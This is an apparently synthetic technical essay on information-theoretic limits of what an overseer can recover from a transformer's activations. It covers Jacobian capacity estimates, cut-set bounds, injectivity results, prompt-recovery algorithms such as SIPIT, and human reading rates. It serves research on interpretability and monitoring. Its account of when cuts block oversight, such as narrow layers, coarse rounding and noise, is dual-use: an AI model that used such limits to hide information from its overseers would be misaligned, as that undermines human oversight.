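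The halving disappears if the second stage can still read the original signal, much as the residual stream lets information bypass a layer. Liu and colleagues also use the Evans–Schulman factor to prove a depth-dependent limit for receivers in which all the logic is noisy, but they don't know whether any design can reach it.

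## Estimating capacity from the Jacobian

Applying the Gaussian capacity formula to each of a layer's outputs and adding the results gives an upper bound on the layer's capacity, but often a loose one, because many outputs may repeat the same few quantities. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of a layer's outputs with respect to its inputs, shows how many separate directions of change get through the layer and how strongly. Converting it into an estimate in bits takes little computation, but the estimate is not a bound without further conditions.

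### Splitting a layer into separate channels

Choose an input to the layer and let x be a small change to it. The output then changes by about Jx, where J is the Jacobian at the chosen input. Suppose that noise ξ disturbs the output, so the overseer sees

y = Jx + ξ.

Assume also that x is Gaussian with variance P in every direction, and that ξ is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction and independent of x.

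The singular value decomposition splits J into a rotation of the inputs, a separate stretch of each coordinate, and a rotation of the outputs. The stretching factors s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values. Rotations lose no information, because anyone can undo them, and they leave this kind of noise unchanged. The layer is therefore equivalent to a set of separate channels, in which channel i multiplies its input by sᵢ and adds noise. The signal in that channel has variance Psᵢ², so all the channels together convey

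I(x; y) = ½ Σ log₂(1 + Psᵢ²/σ²) = ½ log₂ det(1 + (P/σ²)JᵀJ) bits,

where the 1 inside the determinant stands for the identity matrix. Krasnovsky (2025), in *Measuring Uncertainty in Transformer Circuits with Effective Information Consistency*, derives this log-determinant estimate for parts of a transformer.

Take a layer with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1, and inputs of unit variance.

| Singular value | Bits at noise standard deviation 1 | Bits at noise standard deviation 0.01 |
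|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.33 | 9.97 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 6.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 3.33 |
| Total | 3.84 | 19.94 |

With strong noise, nearly all the information travels along the direction that the layer stretches most. With weak noise, the other two directions carry half the information. An analyst therefore cannot determine which directions matter from the singular values alone.

If a layer of Llama 3.1 8B added nothing to the residual stream, its Jacobian at one position would be the identity matrix, with 4,096 singular values of 1. The estimate would then be 4,096 times the capacity of a single noisy number, which is 2,048 bits if the noise is as large as the signal and about 13,600 bits if the noise is a tenth as large.

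### Optimal power allocation

The total of 3.84 bits assumes that the inputs vary equally in all directions. Capacity is the maximum over all permitted inputs, and a sender can send more bits by putting more power into the directions the layer stretches more. *Empowerment* (2013), a survey of work that uses channel capacity to measure how much an agent's actions can influence what it later senses, describes water-filling, the standard method for allocating this power.

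Suppose that the total power is 3 and the noise has unit variance. Relative to the input, the noise in direction i has variance σ²/sᵢ², which is 0.01, 1 and 100 for the three directions. Think of these values as the heights of three sections of a tank's floor, and pour in 3 units of water. The surface settles at 2.005, so the first direction gets a power of 1.995, the second gets 1.005 and the third stays dry. The capacity is then

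½ log₂(1 + 100 × 1.995) + ½ log₂(1 + 1.005) = 4.33 bits.

The equal-power figure of 3.84 bits is therefore not a capacity, even if the layer is exactly linear. At a noise standard deviation of 0.01 the difference almost disappears, because the water covers the whole floor to nearly the same depth. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) applies the same method to a channel whose matrix changes with the agent's situation, as a Jacobian changes with the input. (Its printed formula omits the square on the singular values.)

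Water-filling is optimal when the limit is on average power. If the limit is on peak amplitude instead, the best input to a channel with Gaussian noise is discrete, as *Neural Capacity Estimators* (2021) notes. For example, if inputs must lie between −1 and 1 and the noise has unit variance, the best strategy is to send −1 or 1 with equal probability, which conveys about 0.49 bits per use.

### Examples in which the estimate fails

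Real layers violate the assumptions behind the formula in several ways. In the table, z is the noise, and x is Gaussian with unit variance unless otherwise noted.

| Assumption | Example that breaks it | Estimate in bits | Actual information in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs vary equally in all directions | Singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 with unit noise, but the input to the first direction has standard deviation 0.1 | 3.84 | 1.01 |
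| The noise is Gaussian | y = x + z, where z is −1 or 1 at random | 0.5 | Unlimited |
| Different outputs have independent noise | Two outputs, x + z and z, with Gaussian z of unit variance | 0.5 | Unlimited |
| The slope is the same everywhere | y = tanh(10x) + z, with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and the slope taken at x = 1 | 0.00 | At least 0.96 |
| The slope is the same everywhere | y = sin(1000x) + z, with unit Gaussian noise and the slope taken at x = 0 | 9.97 | At most 0.5 |

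An analyst can correct for uneven inputs by measuring their covariance and including it in the determinant. Noise is harder to correct for. Gaussian noise hides a Gaussian signal better than any other noise of the same variance, so assuming Gaussian noise when the real noise is different makes the estimate too low. For example, if y = x + z and the noise z is either −1 or 1, an overseer who sees y knows that x is either y + 1 or y − 1, so only one bit about x is missing. When two outputs share their noise, the overseer can subtract one from the other and recover x exactly.

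The last two rows show how approximating a curved function with a straight line can go wrong. The tanh unit is saturated at x = 1, where its slope is less than one ten-millionth, so the estimate is practically zero. Yet the output is nearly always close to −1 or 1. An overseer who guesses the sign of x from the sign of y is wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so by Fano's inequality y carries at least 0.96 bits of information about x.

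The sine has a slope of 1,000 at x = 0, so the estimate there is ½ log₂(1 + 1,000²) = 9.97 bits. But its values lie between −1 and 1, so the mean square of the signal is at most 1 and the output can carry at most ½ log₂ 2 = 0.5 bits, whatever the inputs are. At a peak of the sine, the slope and the estimate are both zero. A Jacobian at a single input therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on information.

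### Conditions that give a bound

If the inputs are Gaussian over their whole range, an analyst can get a true upper limit by averaging over them. Li, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp detection of low-dimensional structure in probability measures*, study how much accuracy one loses by letting data update only a few directions of a prior distribution. If the data may update no direction at all, the average loss is exactly the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data. For an unknown x with a standard Gaussian distribution, their theorem then gives

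I(x; y) ≤ ½ log₂ det(1 + M),

where M is an average, over inputs and outputs, of a matrix built from the gradient of the log-likelihood. If the noise is Gaussian, M is simply the average of JᵀJ/σ² over the inputs, as Baptista, Marzouk and Zahm (2022), in *Gradient-based data and parameter dimension reduction for Bayesian models*, show.

The mean squared slope of the tanh unit is about 5.3, so its bound is 4.5 bits. For the sine unit, the mean squared slope is 500,000 and the bound is 9.5 bits. Both bounds hold, but the sine unit's bound is at least 19 times the actual information.

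The averaging has to come after the multiplication JᵀJ and before the logarithm. The slopes of the sine are positive as often as negative, so the average Jacobian is practically zero and would give an estimate of zero. Averaging after the logarithm, which means averaging the local estimates, gives 9.0 bits for the sine, but such an average is not a bound in general. Huang and Zhang (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds and Approximations in Neural Population Coding*, study when this kind of average is a good approximation for a large population of neurons. It is exact for a linear Gaussian channel. In other cases, their conditions include that, given the neurons' responses, nearly all the probability lies on inputs close to the true one. The sine fails this condition badly because it goes through 318 cycles between x = −1 and x = 1, so hundreds of different inputs fit any output.

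For non-Gaussian inputs, Baptista and colleagues require the joint distribution of inputs and outputs to satisfy a logarithmic Sobolev inequality, which roughly excludes distributions with widely separated clumps. They then show that the information is at most a constant times the average sum of the squared singular values, but note that this constant cannot be computed in general.

Excluding clumps is essential. Suppose the tanh unit only receives −1 or 1. Its slope is almost zero at both points, so the average slope is too, but the output still gives the input's sign, which is a full bit. A language model has the same problem in many dimensions, because its inputs come from a finite list of token sequences and its activations are therefore separate points too. A bound from averaged Jacobians would hold for Llama 3.1 8B if a layer received Gaussian vectors, but nobody has shown that it holds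 for text.

An analyst can avoid both derivatives and the Gaussian assumption about inputs by measuring how much the outputs vary. If Gaussian noise of variance σ² acts on the outputs, then for any input distribution

I(x; y) ≤ ½ log₂ det(1 + C/σ²),

where C is the covariance matrix of the outputs before the noise. This is because a Gaussian distribution has the highest entropy for a given covariance. For the sine, whose output has a variance of ½, the limit is 0.29 bits.

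Zhouyin and Liu (2021), in *Understanding Neural Networks with Logarithm Determinant Entropy Estimator*, use determinants of this kind to study how information changes from layer to layer. In their tests, the estimated information passing through tanh units fell as larger weights saturated the units. But they estimate mutual information by adding two log-determinants and subtracting a third, and the result stayed above zero even for independent variables, so it lacks the guarantee that the single determinant has.

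Another approach avoids linearization. *Information Gradient for Nonlinear Gaussian Channel with Applications to Task-Oriented Communication* (2025) calculates mutual information by integrating its rate of growth as the signal strength increases from zero. This requires the gradient of the output's log-density. The paper's test on linear channels used the exact gradient, which an analyst would not have for a transformer.

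None of these methods gives a lower limit. An analyst can get one by building a decoder and measuring its error rate, as with the overseer who guesses the sign of x.

### Computing the estimate without the full matrix

The Jacobian of one transformer layer at one position of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 × 4,096 (16.8 million) entries and fits easily in memory. But a cut through the residual stream must include all positions. For a 100-token prompt, the layer then has 409,600 inputs and as many outputs, so its Jacobian has 168 billion entries.

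The analyst doesn't need to store the Jacobian J, because automatic differentiation can multiply it by a vector directly. A Jacobian-vector product Jv gives the change in the outputs when the inputs move in direction v. A vector-Jacobian product, which backpropagation computes, multiplies by Jᵀ instead. The procedure below uses A for the matrix 1 + (P/σ²)JᵀJ.

1. Run the model on the chosen input and keep the activations.
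2. Draw a random vector v with entries of 1 or −1.
3. Compute Jv, then Jᵀ(Jv). Multiply by P/σ² and add v, which gives Av.
4. Apply A again in the same way to a series of further vectors, making each new vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. This is the Lanczos method. After k rounds it produces a small k-by-k matrix, which gives a good approximation to vᵀ(log₂ A)v.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several random vectors, average the results and halve the average. This works because the expected value of vᵀ(log₂ A)v is log₂ det A.

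Krasnovsky suggests 8 to 12 random vectors for a circuit and 4 to 8 for each of its parts. To compute the upper bound for Gaussian inputs instead, the analyst averages JᵀJv over a large sample of inputs whenever step 3 uses it, which multiplies the computation by the sample size.

One common shortcut is to take half the sum of Psᵢ²/σ² and divide by ln 2 to convert it to bits. This is close to the full estimate when the noise is very strong, but always too high. For singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 with unit noise, it gives 72.9 bits instead of 3.84. Another common shortcut keeps only the largest singular values, which always gives too low an estimate. With the same singular values and a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the largest accounts for only 9.97 of the 19.94 bits.

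### A score for circuits

Krasnovsky uses the estimate to score how coherently a circuit is working on a particular input, hoping to detect when a language model is making up an answer. The score's numerator is the log-determinant for the whole circuit minus the sum of the log-determinants for its parts, set to zero if negative, then divided by the log-determinant for the whole circuit. Its denominator is one plus a measure of inconsistency, which compares each component's activation with the value predicted from the previous component using the Jacobian.

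The first quantity depends heavily on the signal-to-noise ratio. Suppose a circuit adds the outputs of two identical branches, each with a single singular value of 0.5. With equal signal and noise variance, each branch conveys 0.16 bits, and the whole circuit, with a singular value of 1, conveys 0.5 bits, which is 0.18 bits more than the two branches combined. If the singular values are 20 times as large, the branches convey 6.66 bits in total and the whole circuit only 4.32, so the score is zero even though the branches are still identical. Krasnovsky advises tuning the ratio to keep the log-determinant from saturating, but the score then partly reflects the tuning.

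The only test so far is a simulation of a six-node circuit with two parallel branches, averaged over 100 random versions. The score fell as the noise in the nodes increased. However, the simulation kept the signal-to-noise ratio in the determinants fixed, and the first quantity fell only because the branches were made less alike as the noise increased. Krasnovsky proposes comparing questions that have checkable answers with prompts that tend to induce false ones, but defers all tests on language models. The fast version of the score would take little compute, an estimated 2 to 6 ordinary runs of the model, but the score measures coherence and doesn't limit what an overseer can extract.

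### Adding up layers to compare architectures

Zhu, Zhao and Lu (2026), in *Neural Spectral Capacity*, apply the formula to weight matrices instead of Jacobians to predict which of many possible architectures will perform best after training. They treat each weight matrix as a linear channel with unit input variance and unit noise, and compute its expected log-determinant for random initial weights. The result depends only on the matrix's dimensions and the variance of its weights, so they can compute it without building or training the network.

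The score depends on more than a matrix's size. For a 4,096 × 11,008 matrix in Meta's LLaMA-7B, the log-determinant corresponds to about 2,290 bits. Keeping only the largest singular value leaves the matrix the same size but reduces this to 1.8 bits.

Zhu and colleagues also compared ways of combining the scores of successive layers. Foggo and Yu's rule for channels in series would take the minimum. For three families of transformers, the table shows the rank correlation between the combined score and performance after training, with the number of distinct scores in parentheses. FlexiBERT and GPT-2 are language models, and AutoFormer-Tiny models are image classifiers.

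| Rule | FlexiBERT, 500 architectures | GPT-2, 200 architectures | AutoFormer-Tiny, 1,001 architectures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.884 (297) | 0.968 (200) | 0.810 (208) |
| Minimum | 0.178 (22) | 0.813 (195) | −0.173 (3) |
| Product | 0.917 (362) | 0.712 (200) | 0.816 (458) |

The sum predicted performance far better than the minimum on FlexiBERT, but this is weak evidence about how information flows. The minimum equals the score of one layer, and FlexiBERT allows only 24 kinds of layer. On AutoFormer-Tiny, 895 of the 1,001 architectures have the same minimum. Adding a layer cannot raise the minimum, whereas deeper networks in that family tend to be more accurate. The GPT-2 comparison is fairer because the minimum takes 195 values, and the sum still predicts performance better.

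The sum over layers predicts performance well, but it does not measure information, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a number with unit variance passes through two layers in turn, and each adds noise with unit variance. Each layer alone would convey 0.5 bits, so the sum is 1 bit, but the two together convey only ½ log₂(1 + 1/2) = 0.29 bits. The minimum over layers remains a safe upper limit, although it predicts performance worse than the sum does.

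A sum also ignores the order of the layers. *Neural Spectral Capacity with Residual Context for Heterogeneous Resource Allocation within Transformers* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, reversed the order of layer widths in networks whose layers had different widths. The original score stayed the same, but the networks performed worse. The paper's new score replaces the unit variances with covariance matrices that depend on what earlier layers have added to the residual stream. These covariances still come from the architecture alone, not from measured activations. When the new score was used to choose which parts of LLaMA-7B to remove, average accuracy on eight tasks was 3.3 to 5.5 percentage points higher than with the original score.

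### Jacobians of trained transformers

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on 1,000 Wikipedia passages. They multiplied the Jacobians of successive layers to find how a small change early in the network affects the final residual stream. They measured the product's effective rank, the number of directions that carry most of the squared stretching. If pᵢ is the square of singular value i divided by the sum of all the squared singular values, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

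The effective rank was about 436 out of a possible 4,096 for the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B alone, and 6.7 for all 32 layers together. Training creates most of this bottleneck. In OLMo 3 7B, which has the same number of layers and width, the effective rank across all layers fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after it.

Effective rank can understate how much information gets through. Multiplying 6.7 directions by 16 bits gives only about 107 bits, far fewer than the 1,697 bits of the random prompt, and Fernando and Guitchounts describe the bottleneck as an upper limit on how many independent features one run can carry from input to output. But effective rank gives little weight to small singular values, which matter when noise is weak. A layer with singular values 10, 1 and 0.1 has an effective rank of only 1.06, yet at a noise standard deviation of 0.01, the two weaker directions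 carry half of its 19.94 bits. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value is about a million times the smallest, so the number of directions that carry information depends almost entirely on the noise.

The measurements also leave out communication between positions. Fernando and Guitchounts took the activations at the last token of each passage and ran each layer on that position alone, with no other tokens to attend to. In the real model, a change at one position can reach the output through keys and values that later positions read. Fernando and Guitchounts also kept at most 512 singular values in the products of Jacobians. The figure of 6.7 therefore describes how the model responds to small changes along one position's stream, not the capacity of a cut.

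Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, weight each direction by its effect on the model's predictions. Let J now be the Jacobian from one activation vector to the scores that the model gives to the tokens in its vocabulary, and let p be the resulting probabilities. They study the matrix

G = JᵀFJ, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where F converts changes in scores into changes in probabilities. A change that affects only the scores of very unlikely tokens therefore counts for little. If someone moves the activation a distance α along a unit vector v, the predicted change in the output distribution is ½α²vᵀGv, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence.

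They tested this prediction on Llama 3.1 8B and three other models of similar size, moving activations along 64 random directions at 14 strengths. The predicted and observed changes agreed closely. A few directions accounted for most of the sensitivity. The median effective number of directions was 47 for Llama 3.1 8B and 23 to 30 for the others, or about 1% of the residual stream's width. This number was lowest in early layers, and the directions changed with the context.

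G has an advantage over the plain Jacobian because it uses the randomness of the model's own token sampling instead of invented noise. It is the Fisher information that the sampled token provides about the activation. For Gaussian activations, Li and colleagues' theorem would turn the average of G into an upper limit on what an overseer could learn about the activation from one sampled token. The limit would be useful only if it were below 16.97 bits, the most that one token from the vocabulary can carry.

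An overseer who reads the activation itself can also use directions other than these. Shafran and Geva trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from an activation vector, and found that the model's output was only 38% more sensitive to movement along the probes' directions than along random ones. Much of what an overseer can read from an activation may therefore have little effect on the next token, and a limit based on the output's sensitivity would not count it.

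## Finding the smallest cut and testing whether the bound says anything

In the example specification, an overseer who has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B reads one residual-stream vector and wants to recover a random 100-token prompt. Every layer has the same dimensions, so an analyst looking for the smallest cut needs to check only a few kinds of separating set. The table uses the vector after the last layer, which is the same size as the one after layer 16.

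| Cut | 100 random tokens, in bits | 5,000 random tokens, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt itself | 1,697 | 84,843 |
| Residual stream at all positions, at one depth | 6.6 million | 328 million |
| Last position's vector after layer 16, plus the keys and values of layers 17 to 32 at earlier positions | 52 million | 2.6 billion |
| Last position's final vector | 65,536 | 65,536 |

The prompt is a cut, so the smallest cut never exceeds the target's entropy. The bound is informative only if another cut has a capacity below that entropy. The cut across all positions never does, because it can carry 65,536 bits per token and a token has at most 16.97 bits of entropy. The final vector can carry only 65,536 bits in total, which is less than the prompt's entropy once the prompt has more than 3,862 random tokens.

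The change at that length is abrupt. There are about 16,000 times as many 3,863-token prompts as bit patterns for the vector, so an overseer can identify the right prompt at most about once in 16,000 attempts. The threshold is higher for more predictable text. It is about 88,600 tokens at 0.74 bits per token, the figure for the model's own chat answers. The threshold also rises if the overseer reads more vectors. The last position's vectors after all 32 layers can hold 123,589 random tokens, which is below the model's limit of 131,072.

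### Cuts that leave a path open

Suppose the model reads a random 5,000-token prompt and then repeats it correctly. The copy contains all 84,843 bits of the prompt. A cut between the prompt and the continuation must include the stored keys and values, because every new position reads them directly. The last position's final vector determines only the probabilities of the first new token, so a cut through that vector alone gives a false limit of 65,536 bits for the whole continuation. Adding the keys and values raises the cut's capacity to more than 5 billion bits, and the smallest cut is again the prompt itself.

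Leaving out a skip connection causes the same kind of error. Suppose an engineer rounds the output of the MLP in layer 16 to 1 bit per number, or 4,096 bits at one position. The residual stream goes around the MLP, and the sum of the stream and the MLP output can still hold up to 65,536 bits. An analyst who draws the MLP as the only route through the layer would wrongly conclude that no later vector at that position can identify a random 300-token prompt, which has 5,091 bits.

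An analyst can check for such errors by holding every value in the proposed cut fixed, changing the prompt, and seeing whether anything the overseer reads changes. If it does, some path bypasses the cut. If nothing changes on the prompts tried, other prompts may still reveal such a path, so the analyst also needs to trace the graph.

### Tests for a vacuous bound

A cut that blocks every path can still give a bound too loose to be useful. The simplest test is whether the bound is lower than the target's entropy. For a single vector, the bound is higher than the entropy of the 100-token prompt but lower than that of the 5,000-token prompt. Even for the longer prompt, it rules out only full recovery, since the vector has room for 77% of the prompt's bits. If the target is a yes-or-no attribute of the prompt, the bound is 65,536 times the one bit needed to record it, however long the prompt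 is.

It also matters whether the number depends on an arbitrary noise level, as it would if the analyst used the Gaussian capacity formula instead of the bit count. The same vector has room for only 120 random tokens when the noise is as large as the signal, 803 when it is a tenth as large, and 1,603 when it is a hundredth as large.

One way to test a bound is to compare it with the bound for the same network with random weights. A bit count always gives the same number for both, because it uses only dimensions and formats. The bound is still valid, but it can't show that training has hidden anything or made anything easier to read.

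Finally, the bound is irrelevant if the overseer can replay the run, which the example overseer could do if it got the prompt from a server log.

### Why different prompts give different vectors

A ceiling of 65,536 bits does not show that the vector identifies a short prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that it almost surely does in an idealized transformer. The transformer is injective with probability one, meaning that any two different prompts give different final vectors at the last position.

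The proof takes two prompts and considers the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because every part of the network is, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve has no area. The proof therefore only needs one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. If the prompts differ in the last token, the network can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend to the first position where they differ and copy the token there. There are finitely many possible prompts, so the set of weights that give at least one pair the same vector also has no volume, and randomly drawn initial weights fall outside it with probability one.

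Training could undo this only by moving a whole region of possible weights onto the colliding set. Nikolaou and colleagues show that a gradient descent step can stretch and bend such a region but cannot reduce it to zero volume, so the result holds after any finite number of steps.

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, smooth activation functions, random initial weights and step sizes below 1. All 18 model families that the paper surveys, including Llama 3, meet the smoothness condition because their activation functions are real-analytic. Someone could still build a model with collisions by giving two tokens identical embeddings. *TIDE* (2026) reports that ordinary training can come close to this. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, some pairs of tokens with poorly trained embeddings had nearly indistinguishable vectors, and for numerals this persisted to the last layer.

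Most functions inside a transformer, such as activation functions and normalization, are not injective, so a blog post with the same title as the paper, *Language models are injective and hence invertible*, objects that the title may mislead. This does not contradict the theorem. Normalization maps many real vectors to the same result, but a finite list of prompts produces only finitely many vectors, and for almost all weights no two of them coincide.

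The theorem also holds for untrained networks, so it doesn't show what a model has learned. But it does rule out a tighter upper bound in exact arithmetic, because the vector then carries the prompt's full entropy, as in the noiseless networks that Goldfeld and colleagues studied.

### Searching for collisions

Real models use rounded numbers, so Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions directly. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text, a mixed text collection and computer code, and compared the last-position vectors of every pair of prompts, about 5 billion pairs. They found no collisions in any model. For Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two vectors was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.129 halfway through. For the last layer, they report 0.620 in one place and 1.274 in another, both far above their collision threshold of one millionth.

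Five billion pairs are a tiny sample, since there are more than 16 billion prompts of just two tokens. The researchers also took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave 343 billion pairs for each of two small models, and again none collided.

Another test shows how much information a vector can hold beyond what is needed to predict the next token. The researchers took 10,000 random passages from Wikipedia and ended each with the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between any two final vectors was 6.2. An overseer reading the vector could in principle tell the passages apart, although the model's prediction was the same for all.

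### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, works from the vectors at all positions of one layer. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the algorithm can recover them in order:

1. Start with an empty prompt.
2. Propose a token for the next position, run the model on the tokens recovered so far plus this one, and compare the result with the observed vector.
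3. If they match, keep the token and move to the next position. Otherwise, try another token.

For a prompt of T tokens, this takes at most T × 128,256 trials with Llama's vocabulary. SIPIT uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first, so it usually needs far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small, an older and much smaller model, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying tokens in random order took 3,890 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT recovered all 50 ten-token prompts in about nine minutes each, trying an average of 0.21% of the vocabulary per token.

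The algorithm still recovers the prompt if the errors in the observed vectors are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates, so noise can protect the prompt from this method only if it is at least that large.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2 Small. For each position, their method adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's output is close to the observed vector, then looks for a real token nearby. On ten-token prompts from web text, it recovered 66.9% of prompts exactly when it considered up to 2,000 nearby tokens, and 97.5% with 10,000 tokens and twice as many gradient steps. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose embeddings lie close together. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token, while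 the two versions of their method took 17.8 and 30.6 seconds.

With the slower method, an overseer can detect a failed recovery without knowing the true prompt. After choosing each token, the method measures how far the resulting vector is from the observed one. By the end of a prompt, the accumulated mismatch was about ten orders of magnitude larger for failed recoveries than for correct ones.

Both methods need a vector for every position, which gives them up to 65,536 bits for each token they have to identify. The example overseer has only one vector for the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues state that exact recovery is also possible in principle from a single vector, but they leave an efficient algorithm to future work. Trying all prompts of 100 tokens would take up to 2^1,697 runs of the model. For the example specification, the cut-set bound doesn't rule out recovery, and the idealized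 theorem implies that the vector contains the necessary information, but neither gives a practical way to extract it.

### Rounded numbers and long prompts

The bit count shows that one vector cannot identify every prompt of more than 3,862 tokens. This does not contradict the theorem, because the theorem assumes real numbers and the bit count assumes bfloat16. A vector of real numbers has infinitely many possible values, so each prompt can have its own. In bfloat16 the vector has at most 2^65,536 possible values, while the model accepts about 2^2,224,117 prompts of the maximum length. On average, at least 2^2,158,581 of these prompts must share each value, whatever the weights are. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that missing information is not the reason when a tool fails to recover a prompt, but that cannot be right for a long random prompt and a single rounded vector.

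For shorter prompts, the count allows every prompt its own vector but does not guarantee it, and the theorem does not strictly apply to rounded arithmetic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) extends the theorem to every layer, but points out that the proof does not cover low-precision training or gradient clipping, which is common. The evidence on whether short prompts get distinct vectors in real models therefore comes from collision tests.

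In experiments with up to 100,000 texts, von Strauss found no two texts that produced the same activations in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, either at 16 bits per number or after rounding to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced 1,713 pairs with identical activations, mostly in the deeper layers. Telling 100,000 texts apart takes only 17 bits, and a vector of 4-bit activations can hold 16,384 bits. The matches still occurred because the rounding used evenly spaced steps scaled to the largest value in the layer, which can leave most numbers with only a few usable levels.

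Rounding in steps of size δ is guaranteed to keep two vectors of 4,096 numbers distinct if δ < m/64, where m is the distance between them. Each number moves by at most δ/2, so each vector moves by at most √4,096 × δ/2 = 32δ, which is less than half of m. For the smaller of the two last-layer distances reported for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.620, the steps would have to be smaller than about 0.0097. Larger steps do not always cause collisions, but the guarantee no longer holds. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions when only the weights were rounded to 4 bits.

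Some prompts collide, or nearly collide, at lengths far below the point where counting guarantees a collision. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transformers need glasses!* that repeating a sequence's last token changes the final vector by an arbitrarily small amount as the sequence grows. The proof assumes that the effect of position fades with distance. In Google's Gemma 7B, the difference was close to the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Nikolaou and colleagues' closest pairs for Llama 3.1 8B fit this pattern, since they were pieces of code that differed only in a few line breaks at the end. An overseer would lose very little information about the prompt in such a collision, perhaps only the number of line breaks.

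Other experiments have measured how much text a model can reproduce from a single vector designed for that purpose. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) adjusted one input vector until Llama 3.1 8B, with its weights fixed, predicted a chosen text from it. They reached 1,568 tokens of a novel at 99% accuracy, but only 792 tokens of random words. The vector reduced the model's uncertainty by a similar number of bits in both cases, about 4,900 for novels and 4,500 for random words, or about 7% of the 65,536-bit ceiling.

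That accuracy can be misleading, because the test gave the model the correct earlier tokens at each step. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found in *Progressive Cramming* that when training stopped at about 99%, the errors fell almost entirely on the first two tokens, and the model then generated almost nothing correctly on its own. They instead added one token at a time and required a perfect copy at every stage, which gave an average of 1,438 tokens and 4,391 bits. Searching for the vector differently raised the averages to 1,697 tokens and 4,814 bits, so these figures partly reflect the search method and are not upper limits. Both bit averages are still well above the 1,697 bits of a random 100-token prompt. Replacing the bit count with the measured capacity would not make the example cut binding.

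### When a cut inside the network binds

The novels in Tarasov and colleagues' experiment had about 3.05 bits per token for Llama 3.1 8B. At that rate, a single vector could not hold all the information in a text of more than about 21,500 tokens. This is the only kind of binding cut inside the model in ordinary use, although an overseer who sees only the output text may face much narrower cuts outside it. In general, a cut inside a network can bind under any of the following conditions, provided that the overseer has no other source of information about the target:

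- The overseer reads a fixed number of values while the prompt grows.
- The overseer sees only what a recurrent model computes from its fixed-size state.
- Everything the overseer sees passes through a narrow layer with no skip connection around it. To rule out certain recovery of a random 100-token prompt, the layer can have at most 106 numbers at 16 bits each.
- The model rounds every value in the cut very coarsely. At 1 bit per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can hold at most 241 random tokens.
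- Noise limits every route through the cut and stays on while the model runs, as in Murphy's image models with bottlenecks after each attention head.

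## Limits at the overseer's own interface

Everything an overseer learns from a tool that inspects a model passes through an interface, such as a short explanation that a person reads or a single number that a program gets back for each query. The interface is therefore a cut too, and it often has a far smaller capacity than any cut inside the model.

### What a short text and a working day can carry

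An explanation of 200 tokens from Llama's vocabulary can carry at most 200 × 16.97 = 3,394 bits. That is about a twentieth of the 65,536 bits that one residual-stream vector can hold. This limit applies to any text of that length, including a natural-language readout of activations, however good the explainer is.

Readable text carries far less. The cramming experiments give a figure of 3.05 bits per token for novels, and at that rate 200 tokens carry 610 bits. Some of those bits reflect the explainer's random choice of words and carry no information about the target. If random choices account for 0.74 bits per token, as in the model's own chat answers, about 460 bits are left.

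If the overseer is a person, reading speed also limits what they can extract. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, reviewed nearly a century of measurements and estimated human throughput at about 10 bits per second, compared with roughly a billion bits per second from the senses. Over eight hours, 10 bits per second adds up to 288,000 bits, or about four residual-stream vectors.

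The rate measures how much uncertainty a person removes per second about the outcome of a task. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English has about 1 bit of entropy per character, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that pressing a key slightly harder doesn't add to the rate, because it leaves the text unchanged. The table uses some of the rates in Zheng and Meister's survey to calculate totals for eight hours.

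| Activity | Bits per second | Bits in eight hours | Equivalent in residual-stream vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 4.9 | 141,000 | 2.2 |
| Typing English | 10 | 288,000 | 4.4 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 | 340,000 | 5.2 |
| Listening to English | 13 | 374,000 | 5.7 |
| Memorizing a deck of cards | 17.7 | 510,000 | 7.8 |
| Reading English | 28–45 | 806,000–1,296,000 | 12–20 |

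An overseer mostly reads, so the last row may be the most relevant, and its rate is three to four times the headline figure. All of these rates are measured performances rather than proven capacities, and some are world records that lasted only seconds or minutes. People might take in more than the tasks measure. Zheng and Meister consider whether people also take in information unconsciously, but find no convincing account of how this would add much.

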